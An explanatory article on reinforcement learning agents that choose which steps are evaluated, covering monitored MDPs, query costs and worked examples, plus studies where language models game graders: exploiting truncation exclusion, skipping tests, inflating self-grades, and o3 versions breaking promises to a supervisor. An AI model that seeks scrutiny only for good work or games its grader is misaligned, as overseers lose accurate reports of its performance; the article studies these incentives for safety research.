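# Selective reward observation: when a learning agent chooses which of its steps or episodes are evaluated

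## Rewards that exist on every step but are seen only on request

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the highest score over time. Standard treatments assume that the agent sees a score after every action. In many practical settings it does not, because somebody has to judge what the agent did, which takes time or money. Some researchers have therefore studied agents that choose when to have their actions evaluated. Every action has a score, whether or not the agent chooses to see it. This work goes under several names, chiefly semi-supervised reinforcement learning, active reinforcement learning and monitored Markov decision processes.

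### States, actions, rewards and Q-values

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a robot that does household chores. At each step, the robot's state includes where it stands, which plates are dirty and whether there is water on the floor. The robot picks an action, such as washing a plate. The action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number that measures how good the action was. Washing a plate might earn +2 and spilling water −10 (illustrative figures). The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

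In a Markov decision process (MDP), the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. The agent usually knows neither function at first.

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards from now on. Many authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from step t is

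Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the discount factor γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore slightly favours finishing sooner. Many tasks are also divided into episodes, separate runs that end and start afresh, such as one evening's washing-up.

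Many of the algorithms in this literature estimate Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Once the agent has accurate Q-values for the best policy, acting well is easy: it takes the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard way of estimating them, corrects one entry after each step. If the agent took action a in state s, earned r and landed in state s′, the correction is

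Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The bracket is a fresh guess at the return, made up of the reward just earned and the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the robot's current estimate for washing a plate is 4, the reward is 2, the best next Q-value is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The bracket comes to 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, and the estimate moves from 4 to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 6.5 = 4.25.

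An agent that has not seen its reward r cannot compute the bracketed expression in the rule, even though it has every other term.

### Where the scarcity comes from

Each further reward costs almost nothing when a designer writes the reward function in advance as code, but it can be expensive when people produce the rewards one at a time while the agent acts. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial that compares two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per additional patient. After 200 trials, the difference between the two average evaluations is tiny, and the experimenters must decide whether to continue. The usual model for such a trial is a bandit, a decision problem with several options and no changing state. A standard bandit has no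 term for the £5,000, so it cannot represent this decision.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper on practical research problems about accidents in machine learning, describes the same shortage as a problem of supervision. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would maximise something like how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so training relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and that match the real aim imperfectly.

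The paper proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one framework for the problem, drawing heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but its performance still depends on the reward from all of them. In the random version, the agent sees rewards for a random subset. In the active version, it asks to see the reward wherever that would be most useful for learning, and the aim is to keep both requests and training time low. A crude baseline discards every episode without a visible reward and runs an ordinary algorithm on the rest, but this generally learns very slowly. The challenge is to learn from the unlabelled episodes too, ideally almost as fast as if every reward had been visible.

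This was a proposal, and none of the experiments it suggested had been run. The simplest was to balance a pole on a cart with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes. A more ambitious one was to learn Atari games from a handful of reward requests, such as asking how many points the agent got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up. In one variant, the agent would have to take a special action, like pausing the game, to see its score.

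The paper also argued that an agent that rarely sees its true reward has a reason to be honest. Such an agent will look for easily obtained clues to how it is doing, such as the user's reaction on seeing the room. Hiding a mess under the rug breaks the link between that reaction and the true reward, so the agent would avoid it. This is plausible for an agent that maximises reward over all episodes. It does not apply to a learner whose training counts only the episodes it chose to show, because that learner loses nothing by leaving a mess that no query covers. The agent can choose which episodes count in the active version, but not in the random one.

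### Active reinforcement learning

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), a 2016 workshop paper posted later, named the active version of this problem and introduced a query cost. At each step the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the reward. Each observation has a fixed cost c, and the agent's objective is total reward minus total query cost.

Active reinforcement learning is named by analogy with active learning, in which a classifier picks the examples that people should label. Active learning is meant to produce an accurate model of the labels, but active reinforcement learning is meant to produce good actions, so gaps in the agent's knowledge of the rewards do no harm if filling them would not change any decision. Krueger and colleagues cited forerunners including the TAMER framework of Knox and Stone, from 2009, in which a human teacher gives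 feedback while the agent acts. That feedback typically represents the long-run value of an action rather than its reward. They also cited a 2014 study by Daniel and colleagues, in which people rated how well a robot grasped objects, giving one rating for each whole attempt.

Schulze and Evans later wrote the problem down as a tuple (S, A, P, R, τ, c). The first five components are an ordinary MDP: states, actions, transition function, reward function, and a time horizon τ. The sixth is the query cost c > 0. The agent knows everything at the outset except P and R. At step t it takes a pair (iₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is an ordinary action and iₜ is 1 if it queries and 0 if it does not. With iₜ = 1 the agent sees the reward rₜ and pays c. With iₜ = 0 it pays nothing and receives the blank symbol ⊥, which stands for an unseen reward. The return over T steps is

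Return(T) = Σ [ R(sₜ, aₜ) − iₜ c ]

The indicator iₜ multiplies only the cost, so every reward enters the sum whether or not the agent observed it. Schulze and Evans stress that when an agent does something bad without querying, the loss still counts even though the agent sees no punishment.

Four steps of the household robot, with a query cost of 0.5, show how much can hang on this.

| Step | Reward | Query? | What the robot sees |
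|---|---|---|---|
| Washes a plate | +2 | yes | +2 |
| Spills water | −10 | no | ⊥ |
| Washes another plate | +2 | yes | +2 |
| Sweeps the floor | +1 | no | ⊥ |

The total return, which is the intended objective, is 2 − 10 + 2 + 1 − 1 = −6, where the final 1 is deducted for the two queries. The observed return includes the same deduction but counts only the rewards the robot saw, so it is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, and the evening looks good in the robot's records even though it went badly.

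If c is very large compared with the returns at stake, the agent should never query and should act on its prior beliefs. If c is close to zero, it can query every time and run an ordinary algorithm. For values in between, it has to choose when to query, and ordinary algorithms do not readily apply.

Krueger and colleagues named two simplifications in their version. The reward arrives at once, and the agent can ask only about the step it is taking, never about a past or hypothetical one. The first is hard to achieve in practice because keeping a person on call is itself expensive, and some agents act far faster than any person can respond. The second makes sense when the human can see features that the agent's description of the state leaves out. If that description is complete, the agent could just as well ask about a past action, a case they left for later work.

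### Adding a monitor

In active reinforcement learning a query always works. Household supervision is less tidy, because the owner may be out, or a sensor may be broken or cover only part of the kitchen. Parisi and colleagues put such conditions into the model by setting a second process, the monitor, beside the environment. The two together make a monitored MDP. The environment keeps its own states, actions and rewards, which carry a superscript e, and the monitor adds these parts:

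- The monitor state sᵐ describes the condition of the supervision, for instance whether the owner is at home or how much charge a sensor has left.
- The monitor action aᵐ is whatever the agent does to affect that supervision. It can be as simple as "ask" or "do not ask".
- The monitor reward rᵐ is a number attached to the monitor's state and action. It is often a cost, but it need not be negative.
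- The monitor function takes the true environment reward rᵉ, together with sᵐ and aᵐ, and returns what the agent sees. This is the proxy reward r̂ᵉ, either a number or ⊥.

At each step the agent sees both states and takes both actions. The two processes then generate the rewards rᵉ and rᵐ, and the agent sees r̂ᵉ and rᵐ. The problem is difficult because the agent must maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ while seeing r̂ᵉ instead of rᵉ.

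A monitor is truthful if the proxy reward always equals either the true reward or ⊥, so it can hide a reward but not change it. Clipping every reward to the range from −1 to 1 is common in reinforcement learning, but a monitor that does this is not truthful, because the agent would see the −10 for spilled water as −1.

Active reinforcement learning is a special case of the monitored MDP in which the monitor has one state and two actions, asking gives a monitor reward of −c, and asking always reveals the true reward. The general model also allows requests that fail and settings where the agent has no direct way to ask. *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a later paper on exploration in monitored MDPs, gives an example in which the agent must walk to a button and press it to turn monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its environment rewards and receives negative monitor rewards. The model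 also allows rᵐ to be positive, which calls for some caution because a positive monitor reward rewards the agent for being observed whether or not it learns anything.

The environment can influence the monitor; for example, a robot that rolls into the kitchen may come within range of a sensor. The monitor cannot influence the environment's rewards, however, and the framework depends on this asymmetry. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present.

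Parisi and colleagues object to replacing the separate monitor with a delayed reward in an ordinary MDP. Suppose a robot spills water in an empty house and the owner is displeased on returning. Treating that displeasure as a delayed reward either makes the reward depend on a long history or requires a state description that records long sequences of actions. The negative feedback may also never arrive, because the water dries before the owner returns or the robot spills only where the owner will not notice. The delayed-reward model then gives no penalty for the spill. With a separate monitor, the robot receives a reward of −10 at the moment of the spill but does not see it because the owner is away.

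This seems right as a modelling choice, but it is also the designer's stipulation. The separation lets a learner work out that a spill in an empty house is as bad as one in front of the owner, but a learning rule that handles ⊥ carelessly can still lead it to the opposite conclusion.

### Unseen rewards, sparse rewards and hidden states

Unseen rewards differ from sparse rewards, which already have a large literature in reinforcement learning. When rewards are sparse, nearly every step earns 0 and an informative number appears rarely, perhaps only when the task is complete. The agent still observes each 0 and learns that the step earned nothing. When it sees ⊥ instead, the reward is unknown and could be +2 or −10. A common remedy for sparse rewards is to give the agent small bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states. Such bonuses may help a monitored agent explore, but as Parisi and colleagues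 point out, they cannot replace the unseen reward, which is still part of what the agent should maximise. According to *Beyond Optimism*, a task can also have plentiful, informative rewards and still be hard because a few of them are only sometimes observable.

Unobserved rewards are a different problem from hidden states. In a partially observable MDP, the agent does not fully know what state it is in. For example, a robot in a maze may see a door and be unable to tell which of several doors it is. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) notes that in a monitored MDP the reward may be missing, not the state. The robot then knows exactly where it is and what it did, so it can map the whole maze and learn what every action leads to without requesting a single reward. But it cannot learn whether any of those actions were good that way. An agent can also face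 both problems at once, seeing neither its state nor its reward in full.

### To learn, or to be seen doing well

Each query lowers the total return by c, and it can make up for this only if the answer leads the agent to act differently later. To maximize total return, the household robot should ask about actions whose value is uncertain, including some that will probably turn out badly, and stop asking about plates once it knows that washing them is good. If it is trained on the observed return instead, it benefits from asking about a plate whenever the expected reward exceeds c, however little it learns from the answer.

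Such an agent may request a reward observation to learn from it or to have a good result seen. Often the same request would serve both purposes, for example when an action is new and also promising. The purposes can be told apart when the agent requests an observation of a familiar success, which serves only the second, or of an uncertain action that will probably turn out badly, which serves only the first. Most of the evidence on these cases comes from theory and from very small simulated worlds. Krueger and colleagues tested their methods on bandits, chains of ten states and a four-by-four grid, and the main demonstrations by Parisi and colleagues use a grid of nine cells.

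## Why asking only in good states can pay

An agent benefits from having its successes seen only if its training rule assigns unseen rewards a value different from their real one. If the objective is total return, the agent gains nothing this way, because total return counts every reward, seen or unseen. Asking is then worthwhile exactly when the expected gain from the information exceeds c, which is the condition Krueger and colleagues give for an optimal agent.

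The size of the reward does not affect that comparison. A robot that maximises total return never asks about a reward it already knows, or on its last step, when no later decision could use the answer. In the example from *Beyond Optimism* where a button turns on monitoring but incurs a penalty, the best policy walks to the rewarding cell without pressing the button.

A learner cannot compute total return from its own records, because they contain a ⊥ wherever it did not ask. The training rule has to handle each ⊥ somehow, and a designer may choose how without much thought, for example by leaving the entry at zero or filtering incomplete records out of the data. Either way, an unseen step ends up with some value in training, and the agent learns to compare that value with what it would get by asking.

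### A fixed number in place of the blank

Suppose the training rule records every unseen reward as the same number v. Consider an agent that makes a single decision and has learned the expected reward E[r] of the action it is about to take. If it asks, the rule records E[r] − c on average. If it does not ask, the rule records v. It therefore asks exactly when

E[r] − c > v

This condition also holds in longer tasks, as long as asking doesn't affect the next state. The Q-learning update then contains the same term for the best next action whether or not the agent asks, so the term cancels when asking is compared with not asking. The condition fails if the monitor stays on after the agent switches it on, because asking at one step then changes the agent's penalties at later steps.

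With v = 0 and a query cost of 0.5, the household robot asks when it washes a plate, because 2 − 0.5 is more than 0, and does not ask when it spills water. Its table of values has separate entries for spilling while asking and spilling without asking. Counting only the immediate step, the first settles at −10.5 and the second at 0. The robot must have seen the −10 at some point to learn the first entry, so it has the information that spills are bad, but the training rule records it only in that entry.

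The robot also chooses worse ordinary actions. Once it has learned when to ask, each action appears to be worth the larger of E[r] − c and v. With v = 0, spilling water looks as good as standing still, so the robot will knock over the bucket if that saves a step.

A very low v reverses the pattern. With v = −20, the robot asks everywhere, because even a spill it asks about counts as −10.5. It now ranks its actions correctly because it is comparing real rewards, but it keeps losing c at every step long after it has nothing left to learn. If it can't always get an answer, it will also avoid any room where the owner cannot see it, even if the work there is harmless.

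With a very high v, say 10, the robot never asks, so all its actions look equally good and it has no basis for choosing among them. In a task that ends when the work is finished, it also has a reason to delay finishing, because each further unseen step adds 10 to its recorded total.

A single constant cannot reproduce total return in general, because the right entry is −10 for an unseen spill and +2 for an unseen clean plate. If the entry equaled the action's expected reward, the robot would ask only if −c > 0, so it would never ask merely to have a success on record. Parisi and colleagues confirmed in their nine-cell grid that a learner with ⊥ = 0 asks only for positive rewards, and that other constants also perform badly.

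### A loop with a hidden loss

Parisi and colleagues explain the problem with an example with three states in a row, A, B and C. The agent can move between neighboring states. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one move and +2 on the other, for a total of −8, while a round trip between B and C earns +1 and −1 and breaks even. On each move, the agent also chooses whether to be monitored. Monitoring is free (c = 0), and without it the agent sees ⊥.

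Without discounting, the agent does best by going back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0. But if it treats ⊥ as 0, it asks for monitoring on the +2 and not on the −10, so the round trip between A and B appears to earn 2. The loop between B and C appears to earn only 1, even when the agent asks for monitoring on the +1 and not on the −1. The agent therefore chooses the loop between A and B and loses 8 each time around.

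The same arithmetic for other values of v shows how much depends on the choice.

| Number recorded for ⊥ | Apparent gain, A and B | Apparent gain, B and C | Loop the agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −8 | 0 | B and C |
| −3 | −1 | 0 | B and C |
| 0 | +2 | +1 | A and B |
| +5 | +10 | +10 | either |

The agent's choice switches at v = −2. Any lower value makes it pick the right loop, even though at −3 it still hides the −10 and so underestimates the loss. But the designer would have to know the rewards already to find this threshold, and a different set of states would need a different one. Setting v extremely low to be safe works here because monitoring is free and always available.

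In the same example, a monitor could also alter the rewards. If it clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, the −10 becomes −1 and the +2 becomes +1. Both loops then appear to break even, so an agent cannot tell them apart even if it asks on every move.

### Dropping unqueried episodes from training

A designer who distrusts made-up numbers may prefer to leave unseen rewards out of training. In policy-gradient methods, a large family of algorithms, this is another way of choosing v. The derivation below is original, though each step is standard.

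A policy-gradient method runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy's parameters θ. It makes whatever the agent did in an episode more likely if the episode went better than a reference level b, called the baseline, and less likely if it went worse:

Δθ ∝ Σ (Rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(i)

Here Rᵢ is the return of episode i, and ∇ log π(i) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the choices in that episode more probable. The baseline is often the average return of the batch. Now let the agent decide in each episode whether to query (qᵢ = 1) or not (qᵢ = 0), at a cost of c, and let the designer drop the episodes without a query:

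Δθ ∝ Σ qᵢ (Rᵢ − c − b) ∇ log π(i)

If something outside the agent picks the queries at random, leaving the other steps or episodes unevaluated only slows learning. Problems arise when training also adjusts the agent's choice of when to query.

Take a situation in which the agent queries with probability p, and write p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is a parameter that training can move. When the agent does query, the gradient of log p with respect to z is 1 − p. When it does not, the episode contributes nothing. The average change in z is therefore proportional to

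p (1 − p) (E[R] − c − b)

The first two factors are positive, so the agent queries more often in this situation if E[R] − c > b, and less often if E[R] − c < b. This is the earlier condition with v = b, because a dropped episode contributes nothing to the update, just as an episode with a payoff of exactly b would. Dropping an episode therefore has the same effect on the update as giving it an average payoff, so training favors leaving an episode unscored when the agent expects to do worse than average.

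With a fixed baseline b, the agent ends up querying wherever it expects a reward above b + c. The result is worse if the designer sets b to the average reward of the queried episodes. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of episode, with rewards of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the agent starts by querying all of them. The average is 0.5, so the agent begins to query the first two kinds less often. As it does, the average of the queried episodes rises towards 1.5, and the episodes worth 1 fall below average too. In the end the agent queries only the best kind. The query probabilities change gradually, so a short training run would end before the agent reached that point.

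The query cost c does not discourage the agent from querying only in good states. The same c is subtracted from the payoff of every queried episode, so if the baseline is an average of payoffs after that subtraction, c cancels when a payoff is compared with the baseline. The agent also gets no training in the situations where it has stopped querying, which are the ones where it does worst.

The designer can weaken this effect by computing a separate baseline for each situation. Each episode is then compared only with others from the same situation, so the agent no longer gains by querying easy situations rather than hard ones. But if the agent can decide partway through an episode, once it has some idea of how the attempt is going, it still has an incentive to skip the query when the attempt is going badly.

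### How far the seen rewards can mislead

Selective querying also spoils the most obvious measure of progress, the average of the rewards that someone saw. Let q be 1 for a queried episode and 0 otherwise, let r be the episode's reward, and let P(q) be the share of episodes queried. Then

observed mean − true mean = Cov(q, r) / P(q)

where the covariance Cov(q, r) is positive if the agent tends to query when rewards are high. To see why, note that the average of q × r over all episodes equals P(q) times the observed mean. The covariance is that average minus P(q) times the true mean, and dividing by P(q) gives the formula.

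Suppose an agent completes 100 episodes, of which 60 are worth +1 and 40 are worth −1. The true mean is 0.20. The agent queries 90% of the good episodes and 10% of the bad ones, so the records hold 54 good episodes and 4 bad ones. Their mean is 50/58, or 0.86, which is 0.66 above the true mean. The formula gives the same gap, because the covariance is 0.50 − 0.58 × 0.20 = 0.384, and 0.384/0.58 is 0.66.

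Collecting more data does not shrink this error. If the agent had queried 9% of the good episodes and 1% of the bad ones, the observed mean over a million episodes would still be about 0.86, because the query rates affect the mean only through their ratio. Querying both kinds at the same rate, even a low one, removes the bias. Weighting each observed reward by the inverse of its query rate also removes it, provided the designer knows the rates and none of them is zero.

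The observed mean can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose that after more training only 50 of the 100 episodes are good, but the agent now queries 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The true mean falls from 0.20 to 0, while the observed mean rises from 0.86 to 0.90.

An agent that queries for information can also produce a misleading average, but one that is too low. If it asks about 10% of the good episodes and 90% of the bad ones, the observed mean is −0.71. A designer who compared the two agents by observed mean would strongly prefer the one that asks mostly about good episodes.

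### Language models whose answers run out of room

No published experiment appears to have let a language model explicitly choose which of its outputs a grader scores, dropped the unscored ones from training, and measured whether the model came to request scores mainly for its good work. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close, and the closest concerns answers that are too long.

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, they cap the length of each answer, and an answer that hits the cap has no final result to grade. *DAPO* (2025), a description of an open-source training system, argued that penalising such answers could mislead training, because sound reasoning would score badly just for being long. The paper instead tested leaving them out of the update. The model's own output then determines whether it contributes a score to training,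 much as in the derivation above.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compared three ways of handling these truncated answers in a model with seven billion parameters and a cap of about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The algorithm generates 16 answers to each problem, gives each a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and uses the average as the baseline. The three methods differ in how they count a truncated answer. Suppose, for illustration, that out of ten answers to a problem, four reach the cap before finishing, three finish and are right, and three finish and are wrong.

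- With no special treatment, a truncated answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one.
- If the researchers leave truncated answers out of the update but include their zeros in the baseline, each counts as 0.3, the average over all ten.
- If they leave truncated answers out of the baseline too, each counts as 0.5, the average over the six that finished. Running out of room is then better than finishing with a mistake.

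The results follow this order. With no special treatment, the share of truncated answers fell. When truncated answers were excluded from both the update and the baseline, their share rose steadily, and accuracy among finished answers kept climbing while accuracy over all answers declined. The report calls this "a form of reward hacking", meaning the model raised its score without doing the task better. The middle method gave intermediate results.

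The report explains the split with some algebra: accuracy over all answers to a problem equals the share that finish times the accuracy of those that finish. Dropping truncated answers from training rewards the model only for the second factor, so the first can fall. The opposite happened early in a related run where truncated answers earned 0 and about 40% of answers were truncated at the start. Overall accuracy rose over the first 100 steps mainly because more answers finished, even as the accuracy of finished answers dropped sharply.

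This is good evidence that a training rule can push a language model towards going unscored when it would score badly. It is weaker evidence about deliberate querying, because the model had no separate action for requesting a grade and some of its truncated answers might have been correct with a higher token limit. The damage was also limited, since models trained in all three ways were equally accurate with a cap of 32,000 tokens, which few answers reach.

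Other studies of the same practice disagree about whether it makes answers longer or shorter. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, found that the more truncated answers they dropped when training models to write code, the faster answers grew towards the cap. They consider some of this growth useful, since hard problems need long answers, and recommend dropping only some of the truncated answers. *Part I* (2025), the first instalment of a study of training techniques for reasoning models, reports longer answers with a cap of 20,000 tokens but shorter ones with a cap of 8,000. The second result conflicts with the Skywork experiment.

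*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that dropping truncated answers helped at a cap of 8,000 tokens, when about 30% of answers were too long at first, and made almost no difference at 24,000. Penalising so many answers at the short cap adds a lot of noise, and the benefit of removing that noise can outweigh the harm from the incentive. The incentive also depends on how the designer computes the baseline, as the Skywork comparison shows, so procedures that drop truncated answers but compute the baseline differently should be expected to behave differently.

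### Saying "I don't know"

A second group of studies lets a language model decline to answer and gives it a fixed reward for doing so. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) writes the action of giving up as ⊥ and uses its fixed reward to control how often the model gives up. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the reward is 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − τ, so it should answer when p > τ. This is the condition for asking, with v = 0 and τ as the query cost.

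The fixed number a model receives for saying "I don't know" can reflect what an honest refusal is worth to the user, because the model has given no answer. A robot that spills water and does not ask for an evaluation receives the fixed number even though it has spilled the water. These studies therefore show whether language models learn a threshold of this form, but they involve no hidden misdeeds.

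In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on logic puzzles with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a mistake. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability p of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and about 0.95 for λ = 20. With λ = 0, the model almost always answered and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its errors fell below 2%. With λ = 20, it abstained on every puzzle.

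The threshold rule does not fully explain that last result, because a trained model can solve the easy puzzles reliably. A likely explanation is that abstaining beats answering early in training, when the model is still poor at the task, and a model that never answers gets no scores to learn from. The model with λ = 10 nearly stopped answering too. It abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at around step 80, but this fell to 10% by step 300.

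The threshold behaviour came from training, and merely describing the incentive had little effect. When Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading models of the time about penalties of up to 100 points for a mistake, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

The same study also illustrates the measurement error. On a set of mathematics problems, increasing λ from 0 to 10 raised the model's accuracy on answered questions from 88.6% to 95.8%. At λ = 10 the model abstained on 34% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to about 63%, a drop that doesn't show up in accuracy on answered questions.

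*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs in which an answer earned 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward when the chance of acceptance is above one half. In many of the runs the grader was another language model. One such grader, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, and the models trained with it learned to answer everything.

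A strict version of that judge had a less predictable effect. The 750 training questions included twelve about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly. The judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model refused 98% of new questions about former-state capitals it had known. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

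To check the cause, the researchers set the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. The model refused 31% of the unseen capitals when none of the answers were rejected, 85% when four were, and 97% when all twelve were. It also refused most of the capitals that its own judge would have accepted. So a few bad scores can teach a model to avoid being scored on a whole category of work, including work that would have scored well. Once it stops answering, it receives no more verdicts in that category that might correct the habit. The one-step condition doesn't account for this because it assumes that the agent knows the expected reward of each case.

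### Interfering with the test, and aiming at the grader

Coding agents can choose more directly what counts. Programmers check code with automated tests, and an agent that can edit the files can mark a failing test to be skipped. *FrogNano* (2026), a report on training a small coding agent, classes this as reward hacking if the test existed before the agent started. The report's detector looks for these markers, which shows that developers expect the behaviour but not how common it is.

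In a related case, the model controls its own grade. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two models, using each model's grades of its own work to set its reward. The grades rose substantially without a matching gain in accuracy, especially on summarisation, where quality is a matter of judgement. When the self-grades no longer set the reward, the grade inflation shrank, though some overconfidence remained.

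These effects come from the update rule, which makes some choices more likely than others, so they don't require a model to represent its grader. A robot with a table of nine states is as susceptible as a language model. A model that represents its grader and aims for the grader's approval could also avoid scrutiny in situations that its training never covered.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether training produces models of that kind. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants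 the task completed. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader made a much larger difference after more reinforcement learning. A similar trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, though it was weaker on some sets of tasks. Another group had trained a separate model until it learned to cheat by editing its test files. That model shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

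The evidence that this tendency grows during reinforcement learning comes from a single training run, that of o3, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The experiments also varied only what the models believed the grader and other parties wanted. Every model worked on a task that might be graded, and none could choose whether it was. The results make it more plausible that a capable model would use such a choice to have only its good work graded, but Højmark and colleagues did not test this.

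## What a learner can do with a reward it did not see

The Q-learning update needs a number for r on every step. A learner that has received ⊥ can make up a number, skip the update, or estimate the reward from times it saw one. Parisi and colleagues compared five such treatments in three versions of their nine-cell grid, which is small enough that we can trace by hand why each learner behaves as it does.

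### Five treatments in three small worlds

The agent starts in the top left cell of a three-by-three grid and can move left, right, up or down. Reaching the goal earns +1 and ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps. Other cells earn 0, apart from penalty cells, which earn −10. There are three versions:

- Simple has no penalty cells. With each move, the agent may ask to see the reward of that move, at a cost of 0.2.
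- Penalty has the same monitor and adds penalty cells.
- Button keeps the penalty cells but removes the option to ask. The agent switches the monitor on or off by pressing a button at the bottom of the bottom right cell, and it pays 0.2 for every step on which the monitor is on. Chance decides whether the monitor is on when an episode starts.

Under the best policy in Simple and Penalty, the agent walks to the goal by a safe route and never asks to see its reward. In Button, if the monitor was on, the agent also presses the button on the way to stop losing reward for being monitored.

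Every learner used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. It acted at random at first and gradually switched to the actions with the highest Q-values. Parisi and colleagues trained each learner in each world for 10,000 steps, with 100 random seeds, and the learned behaviour was the same across seeds.

| Treatment of ⊥ | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 0 | Asks only on entering the goal | Walks over penalty cells without asking | Walks over penalty cells, switches the monitor on, then goes to the goal |
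| Skip the update | Asks on every step | Asks on every step | Leaves the monitor on, or moves at random if it is off |
| Two Q-tables, joint choice | Best policy | Best policy | Walks into a wall in one cell |
| Two Q-tables, choice in sequence | Best policy | Best policy | Never switches the monitor off |
| Reward model | Best policy | Best policy | Best policy |

### Zeros and skipped updates

The learner that records 0 for an unseen reward follows the condition for asking. It asks on entering the goal, because 1 − 0.2 is more than the 0 it would otherwise record, and it walks over penalty cells without asking. In Button, the learner must lose 0.2 on each of several steps to get the goal's reward on record. It does so because the total deduction over fewer than five steps is less than the +1.

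An appendix reports results for other constants, and they fit the earlier analysis of very low and very high values of v. With ⊥ = −10, the agent always sought monitoring. With ⊥ = 1, the worst of the three values, it never asked for it and never went to the goal. In Button, if the monitor was on, the agent avoided the penalty cells on its way to the button and switched the monitor off. It then wandered without going to the goal and no longer avoided the penalty cells.

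A learner that skips the update when it doesn't see the reward never trains on an invented number. But its table has separate entries for moving with a request and moving without one, and only the entries with a request ever change. In the main experiment, all entries started at −10, and only those with a request rose towards their true values. The learner therefore found the goal and avoided the penalties, but it kept requesting information it already had, which reduced its reward by 0.2 per step.

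The same thing happens in Button. Pressing the button while the monitor is on turns the monitor off immediately, so the agent doesn't see that step's reward and the entry for pressing never improves. If the episode starts with the monitor off, the learner has almost nothing but starting values to guide it, and it moves at random.

The outcome therefore depends on the starting value of the entries, which designers often treat as a detail. When Parisi and colleagues started all entries at +1 instead, the learner never asked to see a reward and moved at random in Simple and Penalty as well, because nothing it could observe would exceed an unchanged +1. The starting value works much like the fixed number v, but it stands for the whole remaining return rather than a single reward.

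### Separate tables for the task and the monitor

Two of the treatments split the Q-values into two tables. Qᵉ covers environment rewards and changes only when the agent sees one. Qᵐ covers monitor rewards, such as the −0.2, which the agent always sees. Qᵉ has no separate entries for asking and not asking, so once the agent has entered a penalty cell and seen the reward, the penalty lowers the value of entering that cell whether or not the agent is monitored. This is enough to solve Penalty.

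The remaining difficulty is choosing one action from two tables. The joint learner picks the action with the highest sum Qᵉ + Qᵐ. In Button this works everywhere except in the top left cell with the monitor on, where the agent walks into the wall. Qᵉ is highest for going down, along the safe route. Qᵐ is highest for going right, across the penalty cells, because that route ends the episode and its negative monitor rewards sooner, and Qᵐ doesn't include the penalties of those cells. Walking into the wall has the highest sum because it keeps both routes open, and each table's value for that step is calculated as if the agent would next take the route with the highest value in that table.

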